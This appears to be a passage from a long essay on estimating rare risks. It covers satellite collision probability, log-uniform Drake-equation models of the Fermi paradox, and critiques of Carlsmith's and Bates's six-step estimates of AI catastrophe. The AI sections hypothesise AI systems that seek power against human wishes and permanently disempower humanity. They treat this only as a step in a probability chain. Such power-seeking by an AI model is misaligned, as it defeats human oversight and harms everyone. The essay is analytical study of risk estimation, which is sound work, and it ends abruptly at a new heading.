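A Bayesian can repair the calculation by using a more informative starting distribution. Carpenter and colleagues treat every position within the region that operators screen for close approaches as equally likely, which typically gives a starting probability of about one in a million for a hit. If that distribution is correct, a million encounters with tracking errors of 1,000 metres would include about one collision, and the operator would dismiss every encounter. The operator would therefore miss every collision,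 as Balch and colleagues complain, but the low probabilities would still be accurate, because only about one dismissal in a million would be a mistake.

Both descriptions are right. The rate of missed collisions covers only the cases where a collision is coming, while the calculated probability averages over all encounters with similar data. The low probability is justified because objects in a vast region rarely hit one another, and the tracking data contribute almost nothing to it. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to inferring that two cars in a large car park are probably not next to each other, without having looked to see where they are.

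Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low probability from poor data supports no conclusion about safety, but they still recommend, for practical reasons, that NASA treat it like any other low probability. Manoeuvres carry their own risks, such as stuck thrusters. About 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is also too small to track, so operators already face far more risk than the encounters with poor data add. In a test on about 11,000 past encounters, the usual threshold would have triggered action one day ahead in 33 of those where poor data diluted the probability, compared with 335 under a rule based on overlapping confidence regions.

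Even for satellites, evidence for the starting distribution is hard to get. Carpenter and colleagues tried to estimate it from past encounters and got surprisingly small miss distances, perhaps because of numerical problems. When Morris and colleagues applied the same method to records from the Hubble Space Telescope, the fit was so poor that they suspected they had made a mistake. They also note that most past encounters involve large distances, so the data provide the least information about the very small distances that matter. For one satellite, the total risk calculated from the flat starting distribution was much higher than the estimate from a standard model of orbital debris. It should have been lower, because the flat starting distribution all but excludes collisions.

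### Chains without data

The false confidence theorem doesn't directly apply to a chain built only from ranges. The theorem concerns frequencies across repeated datasets, but an analyst with six ranges has no dataset, so the sampled distribution is the same whatever the true step probabilities are. Some small region around the truth will always get little probability, but that is no reason to doubt a particular claim, such as "the risk is not above 10%".

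The LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* overlooks this when it extends the theorem to guesses. It criticises an analysis of the origin of Covid-19 that relied on a guess that laboratory researchers would insert a certain genetic sequence in a particular way 10% of the time. The post objects that the true frequency could be 1 in 1,000, which would make the strength of the evidence wrong by a factor of 100. That may be a good objection to the guess, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

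Probability dilution is more relevant. As tracking gets worse, the calculated collision probability depends less on where the object seems to be heading and more on how small the dangerous area is compared with the area the object might be in. An analyst who has only ranges starts at the extreme where only relative size matters. The 1 in 720 chance of a risk above 10% is the share of possible combinations of the six step probabilities, measured on logarithmic scales, that produce such a risk. Operators can defend their comparison of areas with what they know about orbits, but the analyst of an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable knowledge of how often step probabilities fall in each part of their range.

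If there are some data on the steps, the theorem does apply, and false confidence in the chain can be severe. Suppose all six step probabilities are really 0.9, so the chain probability is 53%. An analyst gives each step a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, treats the steps as independent, and sees one trial of each. In the most alarming case, all six trials succeed. By Bayes' theorem, the density for each step probability p is then 2p, with a mean of 2/3, and the analyst is 99.7% confident that the chain probability is below 50%. Any other result would make the analyst more confident still. So every possible dataset leads to at least 99.7% confidence in a false claim that a decision maker would care about.

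More data would greatly reduce this effect. If each of the six steps had 90 successes in 100 trials, the mean chain probability would be 50%. With only one trial per step, the starting distributions dominate, because each pulls the estimate for its step towards the middle, and multiplying the six estimates compounds the effect.

Under the starting distributions, the chance of a chain probability above 50% was only about 1 in 12,000, so a Bayesian can reply that the analyst will rarely be in this position. But that figure comes entirely from the uniform distributions and the assumption of independence, and six trials are far too few to test either.

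## The Drake equation with log-uniform factors

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Sandberg and colleagues, made log-uniform sampling familiar to writers on catastrophe. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of planets, which seems to make other civilisations almost certain, and the lack of any sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues used log-uniform sampling to argue that humans may well be alone in the galaxy, and other writers have since applied the method to catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

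The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake formulated in 1961. It estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In order, these are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fraction of those planets where life starts, the fraction of those where intelligence develops, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable.

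Sandberg and colleagues begin with a simpler case. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a given star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. An analyst who uses the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gets one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

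If the analyst instead draws each factor independently from a uniform distribution and averages the chance of an empty galaxy over many draws, the average is about 21%.

Because the factors are independent, sampling leaves the mean number of civilisations at 100. But the median falls to about 9, and in a quarter of the draws the expected number is below one. A few draws with very large numbers of civilisations, up to 51,200, keep the mean high. This is the same effect as with repeated exposure, except that the repetition is over stars instead of years. If the nine factors were the steps of a one-off catastrophe, both methods would put its probability at one in a billion.

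### Two estimates for the real galaxy

For the full equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected published estimates of each factor. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them and repeated the process many times. The median was about 100 civilisations, but 30% of the results were below one. They suspect that the published estimates are too optimistic and too close together, since sceptics have less reason to publish any. They argue that even these estimates make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

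This procedure often combines one author's high value for a factor with another author's low value for the next. Drawing all the values from one author at a time, as Murray and colleagues do with their experts, would probably produce a wider spread of results.

The second analysis uses distributions that Sandberg and colleagues chose themselves to reflect current scientific uncertainty.

| Factor | Distribution |
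|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Calculated from a lognormal rate |
| Fraction of those where intelligence develops | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
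| Years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The mean is 27 million civilisations, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that the expected number is below one.

### The origin of life

Most of that 52% comes from the origin of life, the one factor that is not log-uniform. Sandberg and colleagues put a lognormal distribution on r, the average number of times that life would start on a habitable planet. The fraction of planets where life starts at least once is 1 − e^(−r). The distribution covers an enormous range because life may depend on the chance assembly of long molecules, and each extra component that has to be right multiplies the odds against assembly.

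With a range that wide, r is almost never close to 1. If r is 10²⁰, life starts on practically every habitable planet, and if r is 10⁻²⁰, it starts on practically none. The distribution for the fraction therefore puts about half its probability near 1 and about half near 0.

Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the fraction of habitable planets where life starts to its most optimistic value, and still found a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. The other factors then multiply to 10¹², so 41% is the chance that life starts on fewer than one in a trillion habitable planets. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) also attributes most of the distribution's long tail of small values to the choice of model for that fraction.

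Lumina, a company that sells modelling software, rebuilt the calculation and got a median of 1.8 and a 48% chance of fewer than one civilisation. It could not explain why its results differed from the published ones. The difference seems to come from the units of the lognormal's standard deviation. The published figures of 0.32, 52% and 41% all follow if r has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, whereas Lumina used 50 in natural logarithms, which is about 22 powers of ten. Both ranges are so wide that the choice hardly affects the conclusion.

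A log-uniform distribution on a rate can also produce a distribution with two peaks. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) use a log-uniform distribution for the ratio of civilisations' birth rate to their death rate. The share of available sites that civilisations occupy is then concentrated near 0 and 1, and follows the distribution that Jaynes derived for an unknown probability.

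Broad distributions on a logarithmic scale do not always produce interior concentration. An analyst could put such a distribution on the rate at which a safeguard fails, rather than on its probability of failing. If the range were wide enough and centred on one expected failure, the step probability would be close to 1 about half the time and close to 0 otherwise. A chain of six such independent steps would have a mean probability of 1.6%, and nearly all of that would come from the 1 draw in 64 where the catastrophe is practically certain.

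### A count and a single event

Lumina also tried other assumptions about the origin of life, keeping the rest of the model the same.

| Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Mean number of civilisations | Chance that the expected number is below one |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from a lognormal rate | 27.8 million | 48% |
| Calculated from log-uniform distributions for time, volume and rate | 8.9 million | 84% |
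| Exactly 16% | 8.9 million | 17% |
| A beta distribution with a mean of 9% | 5 million | 23% |

The two middle rows have the same mean but very different chances of an empty galaxy. In the second row, there is about a 16% chance that life starts on nearly every habitable planet, and otherwise it starts on almost none. In the third row, life is certain to start on 16% of them. This affects whether the galaxy is likely to be empty because its billions of planets share the same unknown fraction. For a one-off catastrophe with independent steps, the two assumptions would give the same risk because only the means matter.

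The two problems also need different amounts of evidence about low values. The Fermi paradox relies on the claim that an empty galaxy is almost impossible, so Sandberg and colleagues only have to show that nobody can exclude very low values. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that life practically never starts must accept at least about a 10% chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty, which is enough to make the silence unsurprising.

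In a catastrophe chain, the same 10% chance that one step is practically impossible lowers the probability of the whole chain by only a tenth. To lower it by a factor of ten, the analyst would have to be 90% confident that the step is practically impossible. An argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely therefore requires low values to be probable, whereas the argument about aliens requires only that they be possible.

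Interval propagation would also support the main point about aliens. In the nine-factor example, the interval for the expected number of civilisations runs from 0 to 51,200, which includes an empty galaxy. Distributions are needed only to give that possibility a probability, such as 21%. Sampling replaces near-certainty with doubt in that example, but in the six-step chain it turns a range that includes certain catastrophe into 99.86% confidence that the risk is at most 10%.

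### Correlated factors

Sandberg and colleagues draw the factors independently. In a blog post, *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg considers how the factors could be physically linked. Life might spread from one planet to its neighbours, gamma-ray bursts might sterilise whole regions, and an expanding civilisation might reshape a galaxy. He concludes that none of these seems to cause massive correlations, and that the factors are probably fairly independent.

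That conclusion concerns links between events in space, not dependence between the uncertainties about each step. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, give a reason to expect these uncertainties to be dependent: a universe may be generally good at producing complexity or generally sterile.

Verendel and Häggström tested how much this matters with a chain of three unknown probabilities: that a suitable planet develops primitive life, that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. Given that we see no such civilisations, they asked how finding primitive life on one other planet should change the expected value of the last probability, which they treat as a guide to humanity's prospects. With independent distributions, either uniform or log-uniform from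 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, the discovery is bad news, because it suggests that the first step is easy and so one of the later steps is probably hard. With log-uniform distributions under full positive dependence, the discovery is good news, because it raises the estimates of all three probabilities. They consider full dependence too extreme, but they prove that the discovery is still good news if the analyst also gives a small weight to independent uniform distributions.

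Dependence matters much less for the headline result of Sandberg and colleagues. If all seven factors had full positive dependence, the chance of fewer than one civilisation would fall only from 52% to about 48%, because the origin-of-life factor alone determines the result in most draws. But the mean would rise from 27 million to about 26 billion, because whenever life started easily, every other factor would also be in the upper half of its range. An analyst who copied the independence assumption into a catastrophe chain would be relying on it for the mean, and in this model the assumption can make the mean wrong by a factor of almost 1,000.

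### Lacki's alternative to the log-uniform distribution

The physicist Max Tegmark used a log-uniform distribution to argue that we are probably alone in the observable universe, which contains about 10²¹ suitable planets. For us to expect intelligent life elsewhere, the probability of it arising on a suitable planet would have to be at least about 10⁻²¹. But that probability could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or lower, so most of a log-uniform distribution over it lies below 10⁻²¹.

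Lacki (2016) objects in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* that this argument leaves the floor undefined. Physics suggests that the observable universe has a finite number of possible configurations, which would allow a floor as low as 10^(−10¹²²). With that floor, the chance that aliens exist in the observable universe would start at about 10⁻¹²². No evidence could then convince the analyst that they exist, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

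Lacki's alternative starts from uncertainty about how many conditions intelligent life requires. If a planet must meet n independent conditions, each with a probability of 1/2, the probability P that it meets them all is 2⁻ⁿ. Someone unsure of even the rough size of n can give n a log-uniform distribution, which makes the logarithm of the logarithm of P roughly uniform. To handle values of P close to 1, Lacki uses a uniform distribution on ln(1 − ln P).

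The floor then matters far less. Lowering it from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ reduces the chance that P exceeds 10⁻²¹ from 21% to 0.002% under a log-uniform distribution, but only from 72% to 27% under Lacki's. With a floor based on the number of possible genome sequences, Lacki gets an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. Other assumptions about the floor and about how often intelligence can arise on a planet give figures from 1.4% to 47%.

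Lacki suggests similar distributions for other complex phenomena. If each step in the six-step chain had such a distribution, lowering each step's floor from 0.1 to one in a million would reduce the mean chain probability from 1.2% to 0.012%, a factor of about 100, compared with 25,000 for log-uniform steps. Admitting more ignorance would therefore still lower the estimated risk, but by much less. The distribution is also harder to justify here, because an analyst who has already split a catastrophe into six steps has less reason to think that each step depends on an unknown number of further conditions.

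### A model from November 2026

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, replace the Drake equation with a model in which each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which others can detect it. They use it to calculate the chance that Earth would have received a signal from within 500 light years during its own Space Age, which began about 65 years ago.

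The average length of each stage has a log-uniform distribution, from 1 million to 10 billion years for each of the first two, 1,000 to 10 million years for intelligent life, and 10 to 10,000 years for the Space Age. Three extinction probabilities are uniform from 0 to 1, and a multiplier for extinction risk around red dwarf stars is uniform from 1 to 100. Spahn and Teufl fix the share of stars with a habitable planet in each run and draw 100,000 sets of values for the rest. To save computing time, they calculate an upper bound on the chance of contact.

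The median of this bound is 7% if 10% of stars have a habitable planet and 42% if 60% do. If planets take about as long as Earth did to reach a Space Age, and that age lasts at least 100 years, the medians fall to 0.9% and 5.4%. Spahn and Teufl conclude that contact was never very likely and that there may be no paradox.

The medians only weakly support this. Earth's having received a signal is a single event, so its probability under these distributions is the mean over all the draws. The results cluster near 0 and near 1, so the median can be far from the mean. If 51% of draws gave no chance of a signal and 49% made one certain, the median would be 0 but the probability of a signal would be 49%.

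The choice of uniform distributions also affects the result. In one example with extinction probabilities of 10%, the upper bound on the chance of contact is 27%. Reducing two of those probabilities to 1% raises the bound to 100%. Spahn and Teufl call their ranges arbitrary but broad, yet uniform sampling makes both probabilities 1% or less in only 1 draw out of 10,000. A log-uniform distribution from 0.1% to 100% would do so in 1 draw out of 9.

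## Six-step estimates of AI catastrophe

Random sampling has also produced low estimates of the risk from AI. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates applied it to a survey about a six-step route to catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, but sampling gave a headline figure of 1.6%. Most of the drop came from the kind of average Bates used, and the rest largely from combining the answers of people who disagreed.

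### Carlsmith's chain

Bates adapted the steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. In April 2021, Carlsmith gave the steps these probabilities:

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
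| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against human wishes than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

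The product of the six steps' probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the steps.

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for every step, which amounts to interval propagation. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), an online discussion of the report, gives the resulting range as 0.1% to 40%. In a footnote to the report, Carlsmith writes that sampling from distributions narrows the range a bit but misses some correlations. According to the same footnote, Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed most important at the time.

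Carlsmith doesn't give the low and high values for each step, but a range of about 32% to 86% on all six would produce the same overall range. If each step had an independent log-uniform distribution over that range, 90% of the overall estimates would lie between 0.6% and 6.4%, and only 1% would exceed 10%. Carlsmith's own estimate passed 10% within about a year. One revision proves little, but this one was well within the interval and would have badly surprised anyone who had used the distribution to predict where further thought might lead.

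### A survey of 42 people

Bates wrote for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It said an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. For the survey, Bates assumed that AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

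| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average of all respondents | Average of experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders AGI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
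| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then built 5,000 artificial chains by picking a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplying the answers. Sandberg and colleagues had combined published estimates for the Drake equation in the same way.

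About half of the artificial chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.6%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the *geometric mean of odds*, which is calculated by converting each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability. When Bates used only the experts' answers, between 35% and 40% of the chains fell below 3%.

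Bates attributes the low figure to an asymmetry between high and low draws. Suppose the first four draws in a chain are 60% each and the fifth is 10%. Their product is 1.3%, and even a final draw of 100% would not raise it. Bates concludes that people who study AI risk systematically overestimate it because they expect high and low draws to cancel out.

This asymmetry lowers the median probability of the whole chain, but it does not lower the mean if the steps' probabilities are drawn independently. If each of six steps were equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%, the chain's median probability would be 0.8%. Its mean probability would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, the same as if every step had a probability of 60%.

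### Why the headline was so low

Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers, without mixing in anyone else's, which lets readers separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the average.

| | Plain mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different respondents mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the plain mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, a factor of 1.8. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the plain mean then cuts the estimate to 1.6%, a further factor of 6. Without mixing, the geometric mean of odds would still have been only 2.3%.

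The comparison is slightly inexact because some respondents skipped questions. The random mixing draws from the answers that exist, but a respondent who skipped a step has an incomplete chain, and multiplying only the answers they gave would overstate their risk.

Bates describes 18.7% as the estimate without uncertainty and 1.6% as the estimate with it, though both use the geometric mean of odds. Bates got 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages, and 1.6% by multiplying the answers in each artificial chain and then averaging the products.

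The order matters because this average gives extra weight to values close to 0% or 100%. This raised the average for the first question, where answers were mostly close to 100%, and lowered the average of the products, which were often close to 0%. With plain means, the order makes almost no difference because the draws are independent. Multiplying the means for each question gives 9.7%, and the mean of the artificial chains is 9.6%. A reader pointed out that finding the mean of the chains therefore needed no simulation.

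### Mixing people who disagree

Mixing lowers the plain mean because some respondents were consistently more optimistic than others. Only ten of the 42 gave any answer below 10%. Five of them gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, so three people supplied 10 of the 19 answers. If those answers had been spread at random across the survey, we would expect only about 0.3 people to have given three or more.

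Mixing spreads the optimists' low answers across more chains. The share of chains containing an answer below 10% rises from 24%, when each respondent's answers stay together, to about 38% after mixing. One answer below 10% keeps the product of all six below 10%, whatever the other five are.

One of Bates's readers gave the example of two experts we trust equally, one who gives 10% for every step and another who gives 99%. Multiplying the six steps gives one in a million for the first expert and 94% for the second. Different ways of combining their answers can give very different results.

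| How to combine the two experts | Chain probability |
|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's answers, then take the plain mean | 47% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 21% |
| Mix the experts' answers at random, then take the plain mean | 2.6% |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 0.4% |
| Mix the experts' answers at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 0.1% |

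The 47% is right if one of the experts has the correct view of the whole problem and we don't know which. The chain rule gives the same answer if we update our trust in the experts after each step. The first step has a probability of 54.5%, halfway between the two experts' answers. If it happens, it is strong evidence for the second expert, who gave it 99%. Our trust in that expert should then rise from 50% to 91%, which raises the probability of the second step to 91% as well. The remaining steps have probabilities of 98.1%, 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.0%, and the product of all six is 47%.

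Mixing the answers instead gives every step a probability of 54.5%, as if we had learned nothing about whom to believe from seeing the earlier steps happen. That would make sense if the experts' errors were unrelated from one step to the next, for example if one expert knew a lot about computer hardware and the other about politics, so that each was right about different steps.

Keeping each expert's answers together can also preserve mistakes. If an expert gives low answers throughout because they misunderstood the survey, mixing answers from different experts stops that misunderstanding from affecting a whole chain. But if the expert has a general reason to think AI will be easy to control, mixing ignores that reason, and it is better to keep their answers together, as Murray and colleagues do.

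Bates accepted that correlation was the most serious objection to the study and measured the correlations between answers to different questions. Bates found more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about how hard it is to build safe systems, and Bates still thought independence was a reasonable assumption. Bates compared the mixed and unmixed results and judged that mixing might have lowered the estimate by about half, which seemed tolerable when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten.

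However, correlations between raw percentages can understate the problem. An increase from 1% to 10% is smaller in percentage points than one from 40% to 90%, but it multiplies the product by 10 rather than 2.25. Comparing whole and mixed chains is a better test because it measures the effect on the product directly.

### Averaging odds or probabilities

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts. Its defenders cite two large empirical comparisons in which it did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also treats an event and its negation alike. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it a 99% chance, the combined forecast is 50%. A geometric mean of the probabilities would instead give about 10% to both the event and its negation.

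It also gives consistent results when new evidence arrives. If evidence should double every forecaster's odds, doubling before or after averaging gives the same answer. The plain mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property.

These advantages apply to combining different people's forecasts of the same event. The plain mean is correct for combining possibilities of which only one is true. Suppose a bet wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each bias equally likely. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, it is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance of winning at 9%, so anyone who relied on it would expect to lose $11 on average and refuse a good bet.

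Bates presents the artificial chains as possible worlds and argues that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. If the chains are possible worlds, the overall risk must be the arithmetic mean of their risks. The headline figure is instead calculated as if each of the 5,000 chains were a different forecaster's estimate.

Another reader showed that the 1.6% is too low for the distribution it summarises. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the chains have a risk above 35%. Those chains alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk. Bates also reports that about 5% of the chains have a risk of at least 50%, and 13% have a risk between 3% and 7%. Including those figures raises the minimum overall risk to about 3.8%.

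Bates replied that either average was defensible and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. In the two-expert example, Bates preferred 0.4% to 47%, because the plain mean is almost the same whether an expert puts the risk at one in a million or at 1%. For a single event this is correct, since raising the first expert's estimate from one in a million to 1% would raise the probability of catastrophe by only half a percentage point.

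The geometric mean of odds also depends heavily on the most extreme answers. When Bates, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question (about four at each end), the estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. It rose because the lowest answers could divide a product by ten or more, while the highest could raise it only slightly.

Bates had good reason to hesitate before discarding those answers, since an unusually low estimate might be correct. But some respondents may have misunderstood a question or spent little time on it, and the headline result should not depend so much on a few people's exact choice of very small numbers. The method also could not use an answer of 0%, because a single chain with a probability of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Bates therefore changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, but left 99.9% unchanged, so that answer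 counted as more certain than 100%.

### What the spread of answers measures

Bates considered the distribution more important than any average of it, and used an example about a house to explain why. Suppose a buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the risk is 50% in houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% in the rest. The buyer should find out who wired the house before deciding whether to replace the wiring. Bates argued that funders should likewise try to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low instead of preparing for a middling risk.

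The example works because the two levels of risk correspond to a fact about the house, but the survey provides no such fact. One respondent might answer 50% because they think a step is like a coin toss. Another might answer 50% because they think the step is equally likely to be almost certain or almost impossible. Only the second expects a discovery to change their mind. Bates asked for single numbers, and some respondents complained that these could not express their views, in some cases because their views had two peaks.

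The spread therefore measures disagreement between respondents. If all 42 had answered 60% to every question, the method would have reported a risk of 4.7% with no spread, however unsure each respondent was. So half of the artificial chains falling below 3% does not mean there is a 50% chance that the risk is below 3%.

Knowing where estimates disagree can still be useful. Bates found that the step in which AI disempowers all of humanity was among the steps that best separated high-risk chains from low-risk ones. The experts also differed most from the full group on this step, averaging 75.9% compared with the group's 57.0%. A funder could reasonably commission research on that step without believing that the distribution gives the chances of living in a safe world.

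### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think that long chains lead people to give answers that are too low, even before any sampling or averaging. They call this the *multiple stage fallacy*, and Carlsmith's report cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on it. One cause is the failure of imagination that Carlsmith warned about, and another is reluctance to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't give a six-step catastrophe more than 53%, or a ten-step one more than 35%, however strong the evidence.

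Bates's survey shows some sign of the problem. When Bates asked respondents directly for the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, their answers averaged 23.2%, using the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying each respondent's six answers and averaging the products the same way gives 2.3%. Bates thought the respondents were fairly consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but the 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each question before multiplying. Almost every respondent gave a direct estimate above Bates's headline figure of 1.6%.

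A few people with extremely low products may account for much of that tenfold gap, since this average is very sensitive to them. The gap also doesn't show which figure is better. Respondents may have underestimated the probabilities of the individual steps, or when making their direct estimates they may have overlooked how many things have to go wrong.

A forecaster who commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* defended breaking problems into steps. In geopolitical forecasting, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash. Asking how likely each intermediate step is usually lowers their estimates, and experience suggests that this makes them more accurate. However, the longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps. Geopolitical forecasters can learn from many past questions whether their corrections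 are too large, which nobody can do for unprecedented catastrophes.

Carlsmith replied to critics that dropping the steps is also risky, because a single overall guess can hide how many conditions a catastrophe requires. As a check, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* repeats the estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is still about 5%. Carlsmith doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

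Another reviewer of the report also used three steps but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a risk of about 77%. The gap between this estimate and Carlsmith's 5% comes from different views about AI as well as from the number of steps. The reviewer expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that even a fairly easy safety problem could be fatal.

Bates merged some steps to leave a chain of four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This tested the sampling, which can give a narrower distribution when an analyst splits steps more finely. It could not test for the multiple stage fallacy, because it reused answers to six separate questions. To test for that, a researcher would have to ask one group six questions and a similar group three or four, then compare the products of their answers.

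### Chains that lead to safety

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's steps may lead people to underestimate the risk because they describe how to avoid a catastrophe. Eli would prefer to ask how humanity could reach a state in which an existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review notes a similar objection from Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate routes to catastrophe than a single chain in which every step has to come true.

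The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether someone assigns probabilities to the steps toward catastrophe or the steps toward safety, because people who are unsure may give much the same answers to both. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and a cautious person gives each an 80% chance. The risk is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, and the person gives each of those an 80% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. A consistent person would adjust their answers to fit the question.

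This bias would affect both intervals and distributions. If someone thinks each of the six steps has a probability between 70% and 90%, interval propagation gives a risk between 12% and 53% when the steps lead to catastrophe, and between 47% and 88% when they lead to safety. The two intervals barely overlap. The bounds are valid only if the ranges contain the correct step probabilities, and asking the question the other way round can show that some of the ranges probably don't.

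### Risks outside the chain

The six steps give only a lower bound on the total risk, and Carlsmith lists several ways a catastrophe could happen without all of them. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Someone might accidentally release a system that nobody found attractive to use. A system that lacks one of the abilities in the first step might also seek power.

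In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith doubted that cases like the first two make up more than about half of the total risk. If they were half, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%. That correction is much larger than the one or two percentage points in the report, though Carlsmith meant the half as a rough upper limit. Neither sampling within the six steps nor putting intervals on them would capture the missing risk, so an analyst has to add it separately.

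The chain also ignores when events happen, a limitation Bates examined in a follow-up study. An AI catastrophe can't happen if, before it does, researchers find a complete solution to making AI safe or another disaster destroys humanity. The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the wording of the question, and its median date for a solution was 2060. In a model that uses only those dates, the solution always arrives a few years after the catastrophe.

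Bates therefore built a model in which the dates vary and the first event to occur determines the outcome. This lowered the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of the reduction comes from other disasters happening first. None of it comes from mixing different answers about the steps, because Bates fixed the step probabilities at their averages.

The model also mixes dates from different people, because it draws each date at random from the survey. Someone who expects AI to develop quickly may expect both an early catastrophe and an early solution. Drawing the dates separately can pair one person's early solution with another's late catastrophe, so the model counts a catastrophe as prevented when neither person thought it was preventable. About a fifth of the respondents expected a solution before a catastrophe, so timing would still matter if the model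 kept each person's dates together, but the reduction might be smaller.

Other changes to the chain's structure could raise the estimated risk. Bates notes that the original chain assumes people build only one AGI. If they built ten, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 40%. The total would be lower if the ten systems shared unknown weaknesses. A single chain omits the number of systems and the connections between them, however carefully the analyst represents the uncertainty in its six probabilities.

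## Testing whether the concentration reflects evidence

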